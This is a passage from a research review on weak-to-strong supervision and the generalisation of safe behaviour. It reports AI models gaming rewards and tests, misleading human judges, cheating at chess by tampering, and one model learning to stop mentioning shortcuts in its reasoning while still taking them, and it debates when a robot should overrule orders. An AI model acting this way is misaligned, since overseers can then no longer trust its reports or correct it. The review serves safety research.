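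This trial shows how much the methods depend on the models and data used to find them, but a single trial doesn't show that they can't work on large models. Anthropic says it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", because one number measures success. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a follow-up in which Claude trained models to do better on public tests of failures such as deception and sycophancy. These problems also have a score to improve.

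### When nobody has the answer key

People who teach a superhuman model won't have correct answers to score it against. In these experiments, researchers use an answer key to train the teacher and choose methods, as well as to mark the final result. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their results against the correct answers many times while developing methods, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets. Uzunoğlu and colleagues need a key to train the trust function. The agents at Anthropic received a score after every attempt.

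The best reply is that developers could find a method on tasks with known answers and then use it on tasks without them. They would need good reason to expect it to carry over, and the evidence for that is mixed. On a harder competition, the trust function trained on ordinary mathematics problems picked out labels that gave learners 89% to 93% of the improvement that correct answers gave. The agents' best method carried over well to mathematics but only partly to coding. In another experiment by Burns and colleagues, models trained on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions did better on average. But on puzzles rated 2,000 or above, which could stand for the problems that people can't solve, they did no better than with no extra training, and sometimes slightly worse.

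Replacing the human teacher with a small model may also make the task too easy. Burns and colleagues list two main differences from human supervision. The first is that a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, since it learns from what people have written. Their large models had no comparable training in predicting small models. A learner that can easily predict its teacher may copy the teacher's mistakes, and such copying removed nearly all of the gain in the test that added the teacher's verdict to every question. The second is that human mistakes may follow different patterns from those of a small model.

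The second difference is that the learners in these experiments were pretrained on text by people who were better at the tasks than the teacher was. The correct answer to a science question, or something close to it, was probably somewhere in that text. Superhuman knowledge would not be in text written by people, so it may be harder to elicit from a model.

Burns and colleagues partly answer this second worry with an experiment on photographs. The learner was an image model initially trained without labels, so nobody had shown it the categories. The teacher, an older model called AlexNet, classified 56.6% of the images correctly. The learner reached 64.2% when trained on the teacher's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so its PGR was about 0.42. Weak labels can thus bring out knowledge the learner never saw put into words, although people can still check these categories.

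Their wider plan also assumes that a pretrained model doesn't already have long-term goals that it hides from its trainers. A model with such goals could have a reason to withhold correct answers, and using small models to train somewhat larger ones doesn't reproduce that situation.

Some of these doubts could be tested now. Burns and colleagues suggest having children of about eight or nine label data for today's strongest models. The labels would then contain human mistakes instead of a small model's, and researchers would still have an answer key. They also propose checks meant to work without a key, such as whether the learner's answers are consistent with each other and whether it disagrees with its teacher when the teacher is wrong. Consistency is easy to measure, but a learner that had fully absorbed a coherent human misconception would pass. The second check still requires knowing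 when the teacher is wrong.

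## What happens when the teacher is wrong

A teacher with limited judgement can pass on errors to the learner. A teacher who grades can give high marks to bad work, and a learner trained to earn high marks will then produce more of it. Training also can't correct behaviour that the teacher never sees.

### Which errors the learner copies

Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* why the most accurate of several weak teachers can be the wrong one to choose. They study linear learners, such as a single layer trained on top of a frozen network. If such a learner is trained on the average of two teachers' labels, its answers are the average of those it would have given after training on each teacher separately.

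In the main case that Li and Cai analyse, the teacher's error $e$ splits into a part $e_{\parallel}$ that the learner can represent, and therefore copies, and a part $e_{\perp}$ that it can't. The two are at right angles. With unlimited labels,

$$\text{teacher's squared error} = \|e_{\parallel}\|^2 + \|e_{\perp}\|^2, \qquad \text{learner's squared error} = A + \|e_{\parallel}\|^2$$

where $A$ is the error that would remain even if every label were correct, because the learner can't represent the truth exactly. The learner beats its teacher when $\|e_{\perp}\|^2$ is larger than $A$.

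A less accurate teacher can produce a better learner. Suppose $A$ is 0.5. One teacher has a squared error of 4, all of which the learner can represent, so the learner's error is 4.5. Another teacher has a squared error of 10, but the learner can represent only 1 of that 10, so its error is 1.5. In Li and Cai's example, two groups of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the learner's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

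Developers who combine several teachers face the same problem. The usual method chooses weights that make the combined label as accurate as possible, so it gives almost no weight to a teacher with large errors, even if the learner would have filtered those errors out. Li and Cai prove that the learner's error above $A$ can be any number of times larger with this method than with the best weights.

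Collecting more answers from the teachers doesn't show which teacher to use. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the questions and both teachers' answers are identical and only the correct answers differ, so a developer without the correct answers can't tell the worlds apart. In one, the first teacher has a squared error of 3.25 and its learner 4.25, so training on its labels does harm. In the other, the same teacher has an error of 11.25 and its learner improves on it, with an error of 8.25.

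A modest number of correct labels is enough, though. If the developer also has plenty of unlabelled questions, the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is at most

$$\frac{v^2 (m-1)}{n}$$

for $m$ teachers and $n$ correct labels, where $v^2$ limits the average squared size of the correct answers. With $v^2 = 1$, five teachers and 400 labels, that is 0.01. The size of the learner doesn't enter the formula.

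In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the learner was 0.70 when errors spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. Real teachers' errors probably have structure, since people and models tend to be wrong about particular subjects. But all the experiments are synthetic, and Li and Cai leave open how often the most accurate teacher is the wrong choice in practice.

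### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can also pass on traits unrelated to what it is teaching. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They made a language model favour a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that referred to the animal and trained a second model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model tended to name the same one. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) builds on this discovery.

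Cloud and colleagues explained this by the two models' shared origin. A simplified version of the argument takes two copies of one model and lets the fondness shift the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, the copies' outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the learner in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$, and the overlap of that movement with $\Delta$ is

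$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\Delta = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

Training the learner to match the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore never moves it directly away from the teacher's parameters, and usually moves it closer. The learner tends to pick up the teacher's fondness as well. If the two models started from different random parameters, the same parameter has unrelated effects in each, and the argument no longer applies.

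Tang and colleagues tested how much shared origin matters, using small language models whose training histories are public. They compared each learner with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often a learner was more likely than every control to name the animal, and its typical gain in percentage points in those runs. The first four rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

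| Relation between teacher and learner | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size (Pythia, 160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

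A shared origin is thus not necessary, but the effect is much weaker without it. The medians also leave out the runs in which nothing was passed on, so they overstate the typical effect between unrelated models.

Other experiments on larger models found a similarly large difference between copies of the same model and unrelated models, but their results conflict on whether anything passes between unrelated models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that favoured cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, another copy of the Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and a Llama model did so in a few per cent, up from none of 1,000 before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. Traits seem to pass between model families more easily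 through ordinary text than through numbers.

Part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training data with a random one, drawn so that each number was as common as in the teacher's writing. In Pythia models, this scrambled data still passed on 40% to 92% of the teacher's preference. In OLMo models it passed on 5% to 36%, so something in the order or context of the numbers matters too.

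*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that copies of the same model can pass on more serious traits than a fondness for cats. In one experiment, a teacher was trained to count letters and then answered 11,000 unrelated questions. A learner trained on those answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%, while a control trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Learners trained only on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of their games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The learners always fell short of their teacher, and the strength of the effect depended heavily on the training set-up.

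Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think subliminal learning is too fragile to pass traits on reliably. They mostly used LoRA, a cheap form of training that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole network. In one case, the learner named wolves 50.4% of the time when given the same introductory instruction as in training and 12.9% without it, against 8.9% before training. When they trained the whole network, the effect disappeared. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when training the whole of a much smaller model, so the paper's title goes too far, though the effect is fragile.

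Developers can't tell what training data will teach a model by reading it for objectionable content. The risk of missing something is greatest when a new model trains on text written by an older model from the same base, and lower in the weak-to-strong experiments, where the teacher is a smaller model.

### Grades that the learner exploits

A learner that trains on grades can be harmed by its teacher's mistakes even if it shares nothing with the teacher. Chat assistants usually train on grades from a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons and is an imperfect substitute for their judgment. The more the learner optimises its score, the more it finds answers that the reward model overrates.

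Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with an artificial teacher. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and had it label comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and optimised a language model against each of them. The small model's score kept rising during training, while the true score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they described the true score by

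$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learner's answers have moved from where they started. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data it learned from.

The true score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where its derivative is zero, and returns to its starting value of zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the score peaks at 2.7 when $d$ is 2.7 and returns to zero when $d$ is 7.4. Whatever the constants, a learner that moves about 2.7 times as far as the peak has lost everything it gained from training. As with early stopping on a weak teacher's labels, finding the peak requires the true score.

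*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that skip the reward model and train directly on people's comparisons. The same formula fitted the results well when GPT-4's verdicts stood in for the truth. Correcting for the tendency to reward longer answers did not remove overoptimization and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found a clean rule for how the formula's constants depend on the amount of data. A developer would need such a rule to decide how many comparisons to buy.

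People can be fooled too, so replacing the reward model with human judges doesn't solve the problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people had only a few minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long texts and each of its solutions to programming problems. After training on human preferences, the model convinced its judges more often but wasn't correct more often. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs.

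In a comparison in the same paper, the reward was correctness itself. The model became more accurate, but the judges' approval rose only slightly or even fell. The judges often marked themselves unsure on the questions, because the model had no incentive to explain itself well. A teacher who can judge only by the explanation would therefore have preferred the less accurate model, which had learned to persuade because it was trained on approval.

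Work from 2026 found that reinforcement learning against a weak judge raised a model's scores without raising its accuracy, and that doing supervised training first fixed most of this problem.

Programs that grade automatically have similar flaws. ITmedia (2026), a Japanese technology news outlet, reported that Anthropic reviewed the environments in which it trains its Claude models and found problems in more than 10% of them. Some let the model collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, and others were broken or misconfigured. The company had also undone three days of training on one model in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking.

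The newest models cheat less than some of their rivals. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), the security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios where cheating was possible. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time, while several models from other companies were above 10%. Gray Swan wants the rate very close to zero because agents get such opportunities many times a day. At 4.1%, an agent that gets 20 opportunities has a 57% chance of cheating at least once, if each is independent.

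### What the teacher can't see

When an agent exploits its teacher's grading, it leaves evidence that a more careful check of the work can find. A blind spot is harder to deal with because the teacher doesn't know there is anything to check.

Training can make a model's cheating harder to detect. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them.

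The model mostly learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts while continuing to take them. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words about cheating appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning over the training run, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

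If the 26% increase means 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. A developer who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the problem had more than halved when it was growing. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, the wording stayed about the same throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. These figures come from a small run that played no part in any production model, so they may not carry over exactly to larger runs.

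Google's policy is therefore to avoid training directly against its monitors. The report, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, explains that this keeps the monitors useful. Under this policy, a developer who reads a plan to cheat can't penalize the plan and has to discourage the cheating some other way. The policy also may not be enough, since Mowshowitz adds that monitoring is getting harder anyway and suspects that indirect pressure on the reasoning is one of the causes.

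The choice of tests can also hide a learner's flaws. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. A learner trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French to 23.5% of questions containing women's names and to none containing men's names. Testing with only men's names would have missed the problem.

Anthropic had a similar problem with its flawed training environments. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at the company reported on a version of Claude trained on some of the worst of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), this model cheated on other graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary model on safety tests that involved no grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that a grader would score its response, it could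 be led to do things it had refused before, which a safety test that doesn't mention grades would not detect.

### Whether to obey a fallible teacher

When a teacher can be wrong, a capable learner might serve them better by working out what they want than by doing what they say. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) compares two robots that receive a person's orders one at a time. The person has consistent preferences but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve those preferences. One robot carries out every order, while the other estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far and does whatever best fits that estimate, even if that means disobeying the latest order.

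Suppose a person tells a self-driving car which of two routes to take each morning, and on 30% of mornings picks the wrong one through inattention. A car that always obeys is wrong equally often, while a car that follows the majority of the last five choices is wrong on only 16% of mornings. The random errors cancel out, which is also how an agent trained to imitate a teacher can surpass it. If the person always picks the worse route, the car learns the wrong preference, and disobeying never helps.

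Milli and colleagues conclude that a robot with a perfect model of the person can always do better than a blindly obedient one. They think that in the long term, robots should decide intelligently when to obey. For example, a self-driving car should give way when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not when a child switches it to manual driving by accident.

The result depends on the robot's model of the person. Suppose the car's model includes only travel time and tolls, and its owner always picks the slower of two free roads because the faster one is too steep for a trailer. Neither travel time nor tolls can explain that choice, so the car treats each order as a mistake and takes the steep road. Milli and colleagues find that, in general, a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about is less obedient than it should be.

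The opposite mistake is much less harmful. If the car's model includes things the owner doesn't care about, such as the colour of the houses, the car can usually find some reason for an order, so it tends to obey. In their analysis, such a robot still does better than one that always obeys. They therefore recommend giving robots models with too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing a feature. After a single order, the best estimate of the person's preferences is nearly always one under which that order was right, so a robot with an adequate model should nearly always obey the first order. If the robot would disobey it, its model probably lacks a feature, and the robot should become more obedient.

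Supporters of deference can accept all of this and still want the robot to obey. The argument for disobedience holds only if the robot's model is good enough, and the robot has to judge that with the same model. In the trailer example, more orders don't help, because the robot explains each one away. The owner can take the wheel as a last resort, but a robot that overrules orders may also override the owner's steering.

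Wrongly overruling a teacher can also do much more harm than rightly overruling one does good. Suppose a learner is right 95% of the time when it wants to overrule its teacher, and gains 1 point each time it is right. In the other 5%, the teacher was trying to prevent an irreversible mistake, and the learner loses 30 points by overruling it. On average, the learner loses 0.55 points each time it overrules the teacher (0.95 − 1.5).

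A learner that has surpassed its teacher has a further reason to defer. A teacher who can't judge the learner's answers can't judge its reasons for disobeying, either. Justified and unjustified disobedience then look the same to the teacher, who loses the chance to correct the learner when correction matters most. But deference protects people only if the teacher's orders are at least safe.

The two sides come closest to agreeing on what a learner should do when it disagrees with the teacher and there is time to talk. It can object and then do as the teacher decides. In the trailer example, the car would point out that the other road is quicker, and the owner would reply that it is too steep, which would give the car the feature its model lacked.

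## Safe behaviour on unseen tasks and in unseen surroundings

An agent that defers to a sound teacher can still do harm later, on tasks and in places it wasn't taught to handle. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem in small games, using agents that learned from rewards rather than from a person and were penalised for touching lava. Each agent then had one attempt at each new level, where the lava was in a different place. Agents that played the training levels perfectly still ran into lava on the new ones.

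### Lava on new levels

The simplest levels were five-by-five grids with one lava square and one goal. Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure, and touching lava counted as a catastrophe. After training on 1,000 grids, a standard agent still touched lava on some new ones.

Two changes reduced catastrophes significantly. In the first, the researchers trained nine networks separately and the agent acted on their average estimate of each action's value, so one network's bad estimate rarely decided the move. The second added a blocker like the one Saunders and colleagues used in Atari games, but trained on catastrophes recorded in the simulator instead of on a person's decisions. With more than 100 training grids, agents with the blocker reached fewer goals than the standard agent, possibly because the blocker also stopped safe moves.

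Averaging did not help significantly in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues suspect timing explains the difference. On the grid, the agent touches lava one step after the bad move. In CoinRun, it jumps, cannot change course in mid-air, and lands in the lava several steps later. A blocker that recognises only the last action before a catastrophe would have the same trouble.

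The networks' disagreement was still somewhat useful for predicting danger. Kenton and colleagues trained five CoinRun agents and used the average of their value estimates and the spread between them to predict whether the agent was about to fall into lava. With ten training levels, including the spread improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead, or after training on 25 levels. The researchers propose using such a signal to call a person for help. But the prediction is most accurate one step ahead, when the agent may already be in the air and a person may be unable to prevent the fall.

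### When the ability transfers and the goal doesn't

An agent can also make every jump and head for the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives this failure a formal definition, which compares two explanations of what the agent does in the new environment. Under one, the agent is pursuing some reward function, and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of its behaviour $\tau$ averaged over the candidate rewards. Under the other, it is a mechanism with no goal, which gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. The goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

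$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

This can happen only if training is varied enough to give the agent a robust ability, and if some substitute goal coincides with the intended one in training but not afterwards. In the standard CoinRun levels the coin is always at the right-hand end, so going right earns as much reward as getting the coin and is probably easier to learn. When the researchers put coins elsewhere, the agent usually ran past them to the end.

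Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also found them elsewhere in the level. A mouse in a maze game needed more variety. After training with cheese always in the top right corner, it kept heading there when the cheese moved. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner during training, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

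Varied training helps only if it distinguishes the intended goal from the alternatives. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, so the developer could not have known which the agent would choose. In a third game, the agent earned points for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent often collected keys it would never need before opening the remaining chests.

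Safety rules can go wrong in the same way. The learner driver, for example, may have learned to keep to 30 instead of obeying the sign. One remedy is to let the agent keep learning after deployment. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept training on the new levels, without any information about rewards there, learned to go for the coin. This does not meet the strict condition for transfer, which allows no data from the new environment.

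The evidence comes mostly from games. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for goal misgeneralisation in general-purpose agents as a "single weak positive". The study behind that rating may have recorded random or inconsistent behaviour rather than goal misgeneralisation.

### Copying a safe teacher on new tasks

Slutzky and colleagues argue that training on more tasks would not fully solve the problem, because safe behaviour has a difficulty of its own. They trained pairs of learners by imitation. In each pair, one learner copied a teacher that takes precautions, and the other copied a teacher that does the same tasks but ignores safety. They then measured how closely each learner matched its own teacher on tasks kept out of training.

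They did this in three settings:

- **Linear control.** The learner steers a simulated machine whose state changes in proportion to its commands and to outside disturbances. The task specifies which deviations matter most. The safe teacher prepares for the worst possible disturbance.
- **A quadcopter.** The learner flies a simulated drone to a target, after training on 30 targets, and the researchers test it on 10 others. One safe teacher avoids 25 forbidden cubes. Another copes with a force of up to a fifth of the drone's weight, pushing in the most harmful direction.
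- **Customer records.** A language model creates and updates records through a web browser, with 24 kinds of task for training and 6 for testing. The safe teacher, GPT-5.2, follows seven rules, such as warning the user before saving personal information or entering a phone number that doesn't have ten digits. Only the teacher's instructions contain the rules, so the learner has to pick them up from examples.

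| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, learning the controller directly | Safe | 1.21 | 1,265.53 |
| | Unsafe | 13.21 | 14.16 |
| Linear control, learning from sampled actions | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
| | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, forbidden cubes | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| | Safe, disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
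| Customer records | Safe | 16.48% | 25.94% |
| | Unsafe | 15.77% | 16.93% |

For linear control and the quadcopter, the error is the squared distance between the learner's output and the teacher's, relative to the size of the teacher's output and multiplied by 10,000. An error of 1,265.53 therefore means the learner is typically off by about 36%, and 14.16 means about 4%. The quadcopter learners were off by 12% and 14% with the safe teachers and 5% with the unsafe one. For customer records, the error is the share of actions that did not exactly match the teacher's.

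The learners copied both kinds of teacher about equally well on familiar tasks. On new customer-record tasks, the error rose by about 9 percentage points with the safe teacher and by 1 with the unsafe one. In the linear setting where the learner studied the controller directly, it generalised badly from the safe teacher even with 64,000 training tasks, so having too few tasks can't fully explain the result there.

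The two learners did not always perform equally well on training tasks. In a larger version of the linear problem, with 20 dimensions instead of 10, the error on these tasks was 187.80 with the safe teacher and 45.71 with the unsafe one. On new tasks, the errors were 1,463.38 and 46.91. The learner with the safe teacher did worse partly because it had not fully learned the training tasks, but the gap was much wider on new tasks.

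### Why precautions are harder to extend

Suppose a drone's target lies behind a block it must not enter, and the target moves half a metre to the right. A teacher that ignores the block changes course only slightly, so a learner can estimate the new course by averaging the courses to nearby targets. But a teacher that avoids the block may switch from passing it on the left to passing it on the right, and the average of those two routes leads into the block.

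Slutzky and colleagues make this idea precise for linear control, and for disturbances rather than forbidden areas. The state $x_t$, the command $u_t$ and the disturbance $w_t$ determine the next state:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t$$

The reward at each step is $-x_t^\top Q x_t - u_t^\top R u_t$, which penalises deviations and large commands. The matrix $Q$ specifies the task. For each $Q$, the best command is the current state multiplied by a matrix. This matrix is $K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)$ if the teacher maximises only the expected reward, and $K_{\text{safe}}(Q)$ if it optimises the result under the worst disturbance of limited total size.

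How sharply such a matrix changes with the task is its Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between the change in $K$ and the change in $Q$. With a constant of 0.5, two tasks that differ by 0.1 have controllers that differ by at most 0.05. A larger constant allows bigger jumps between neighbouring tasks, which generally makes a rule harder to learn from examples. Theorem 1 compares the two constants:

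$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,\big(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big)}\;\text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Here $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector, and likewise for the other matrices. The alignment factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the machine's slowest-settling direction matches the one in which commands have the strongest effect and take the least effort.

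The proof has three steps:

1. The unsafe constant is at most $2\|A\|\|B\|\|R^{-1}\|(1+2\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)$.
2. Under the assumptions below, the safe problem splits into separate one-dimensional problems that have exact solutions. One of these shows that the safe constant is at least $\alpha^3\|B\|\|R^{-1}\|/(1-\|A\|)$.
3. Dividing the second bound by the first, and leaving out the factor $1/(1-\|A\|)$, gives the theorem.

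The theorem needs three assumptions. The machine must settle quickly by itself, which limits $\|A\|$. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $D$ must be symmetric and commute with each other and with $R$, so that each direction can be treated separately. In the direction that determines $\alpha$, the machine must have some dynamics and some disturbance.

The coefficient can be arbitrarily large, but it can also fall below one, in which case the theorem no longer shows that the safe constant is larger. With the values from one of the paper's experiments ($\|B\| = 0.5$, $\|R^{-1}\| = 1$, $\alpha = 0.9$), the coefficient equals $0.243/\|A\|$, which is 4.9 when $\|A\| = 0.05$ and 0.81 when $\|A\| = 0.3$. Keeping the factor left out in step 3 raises the second figure to 1.16, and the coefficient then stays above one for every $\|A\|$ the assumptions allow, up to about 0.36.

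Poor alignment is a more serious limit because the coefficient depends on $\alpha^3$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\|A\| = 0.3$, even the improved coefficient is only 0.2. The largest coefficients are also less impressive than they look, because they occur when $\|A\|$ is close to zero, where the machine settles almost at once and the unsafe controller hardly changes from task to task.

Slutzky and colleagues also estimated both constants in 90 random systems that were not built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The safe constant was consistently larger, which supports the conclusion more broadly than the theorem does. However, a Lipschitz constant measures only the steepest change, so a teacher could have a large constant because of one sharp switch that few real tasks come near. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on earlier work to connect the constant to generalisation.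 Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, which asks for advice in unfamiliar states, depends on a similar condition. It can reuse old advice only if safety changes gradually between similar states.

### From copying errors to harm

These errors measure distance from the teacher's action, not harm. A drone that is 12% off its teacher's commands may clear a forbidden cube or clip it, and the results include no count of cubes entered. Slutzky and colleagues chose this measure because precautions change how much reward is attainable, so comparing rewards would be misleading. They also measured the errors in situations that the teacher reached. Like any clone, a learner acting alone would drift into other situations.

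With customer records, exact matching probably exaggerates some mistakes, because a learner that warned the user correctly but in different words from the safe teacher would count as wrong. Errors on familiar tasks were nearly equal, so wording can't easily explain the whole gap unless the learner had memorised the phrases that go with those tasks. The measure can also understate harm, because a demonstration has about ten actions, and a learner that skips the one warning but gets everything else right scores about 90%.

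The study's language model had only a billion parameters and was not given the rules. A larger model may already treat a calendar entry that is due before it starts as a mistake. Developers can also write the rules into a model's instructions, which worked well in Pochampally's tests of when models ask for approval. The study covers only imitation, so it does not show whether a learner that practises with a penalty for unsafe results would do better.

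Ability also does not always transfer as smoothly as it did here. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) finds that language model agents get worse at using tools when the tools and their interfaces change. Agents trained on examples and agents trained on rewards both got worse, but in different ways. Those trained on examples tended to overfit to particular sequences of actions.

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested the safety of agents that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. They trained the agents using eight reinforcement learning methods that limit a safety cost during training. Each agent trained on one patient from its group (for example, adults with type 1 diabetes) and was tested on nine others. The main measure was the share of time a patient's blood glucose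 stayed in the healthy range.

Seven of the eight methods kept the training patient in range 83% to 89% of the time. On new patients, that share fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth method did badly on both, at 37% and 39%, so its lack of a gap isn't a sign of good transfer. A loss is unsurprising when the methods train on a single patient. Still, the result shows that meeting a safety limit in training is weak evidence of meeting it elsewhere. It doesn't show that safety transfers worse than ability, because doing the job and staying safe are nearly the same thing in this task.

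### Taking a safe guide into a new environment

A learner's own caution may not carry over to a new setting, but a teacher whose caution does carry over can accompany it. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses a teacher policy called the safe guide, or SaGui. The guide trains without information about the later task, in a laboratory or simulator where accidents do no harm. It gets a penalty for unsafe contact and a small reward for moving, so it learns to explore widely without hitting anything.

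In the real environment, a new learner works on the actual task with the guide's help:

1. The learner acts at the start of each episode.
2. After the first unsafe event, the guide takes over until the episode ends.
3. The learner also earns a bonus for acting as the guide would. The bonus grows when the learner is unsafe and shrinks as it becomes safer.

Yang and colleagues prove that any policy that is safe in the first environment is also safe in the second, under three assumptions. Both environments must offer the same actions, the second must tolerate at least as much unsafe contact as the first, and the guide's view of the second must preserve everything that affects safety. The last assumption matters most. A guide that sees its own position and that of a hazard can ignore where the goal is, but if a new kind of hazard appears, the guarantee no longer applies.

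The researchers tested this with simulated robots that had to reach a goal among hazards, in three environments of increasing difficulty. The number of unsafe contacts per episode had to stay under a limit. Only SaGui and EGPO, which takes over when the teacher would be unlikely to choose the learner's action, stayed under it throughout training. EGPO needed a teacher who already knew the task, and its learner, unlike SaGui's, was unsafe when it acted alone. Methods that learned from scratch broke the limit early on, and in the hardest environment they never became safe. A version that handed over control on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything unsafe had happened, also broke the limit in the two harder environments.

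Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, apply a similar scheme to changing lanes on a motorway. Their teacher trains on a simpler road, where it is rewarded only for moving. In the target environment, the teacher takes over for the rest of the episode once the learner gets too close to another vehicle. The threshold for "too close" loosens as takeovers become rarer. Huang and colleagues also give less weight to training examples from takeovers in which the teacher did something the learner would hardly ever do.

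The table shows crashes per 100 test drives. In the last column, the surrounding cars follow paths recorded on a motorway in the United States.

| Method | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive teacher guidance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| EGPO | 1 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Learner starts as a copy of the teacher | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| No teacher, PPO-Lag | 5 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
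| No teacher, SAC-Lag | 6 | 8 | 9 | 39 |

In medium traffic, the finished learner surpassed its cautious but slow teacher, earning a reward of 47.34 compared with 30.37 for the teacher alone. Both had a crash rate of 1 in 100. Every method crashed more often in the recorded traffic, which is a harder test. The learner's crash rate rose to 9 in 100, and its advantage over a learner that merely started from the teacher's policy shrank to a single crash. Recorded cars can't brake to avoid a collision, which may account for part of the increase.

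Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the return of the teacher and learner together can differ from the teacher's alone. The bound doesn't guarantee safety, and it is about as loose as the similar bound for EGPO's rule.

### Where safe behaviour did transfer

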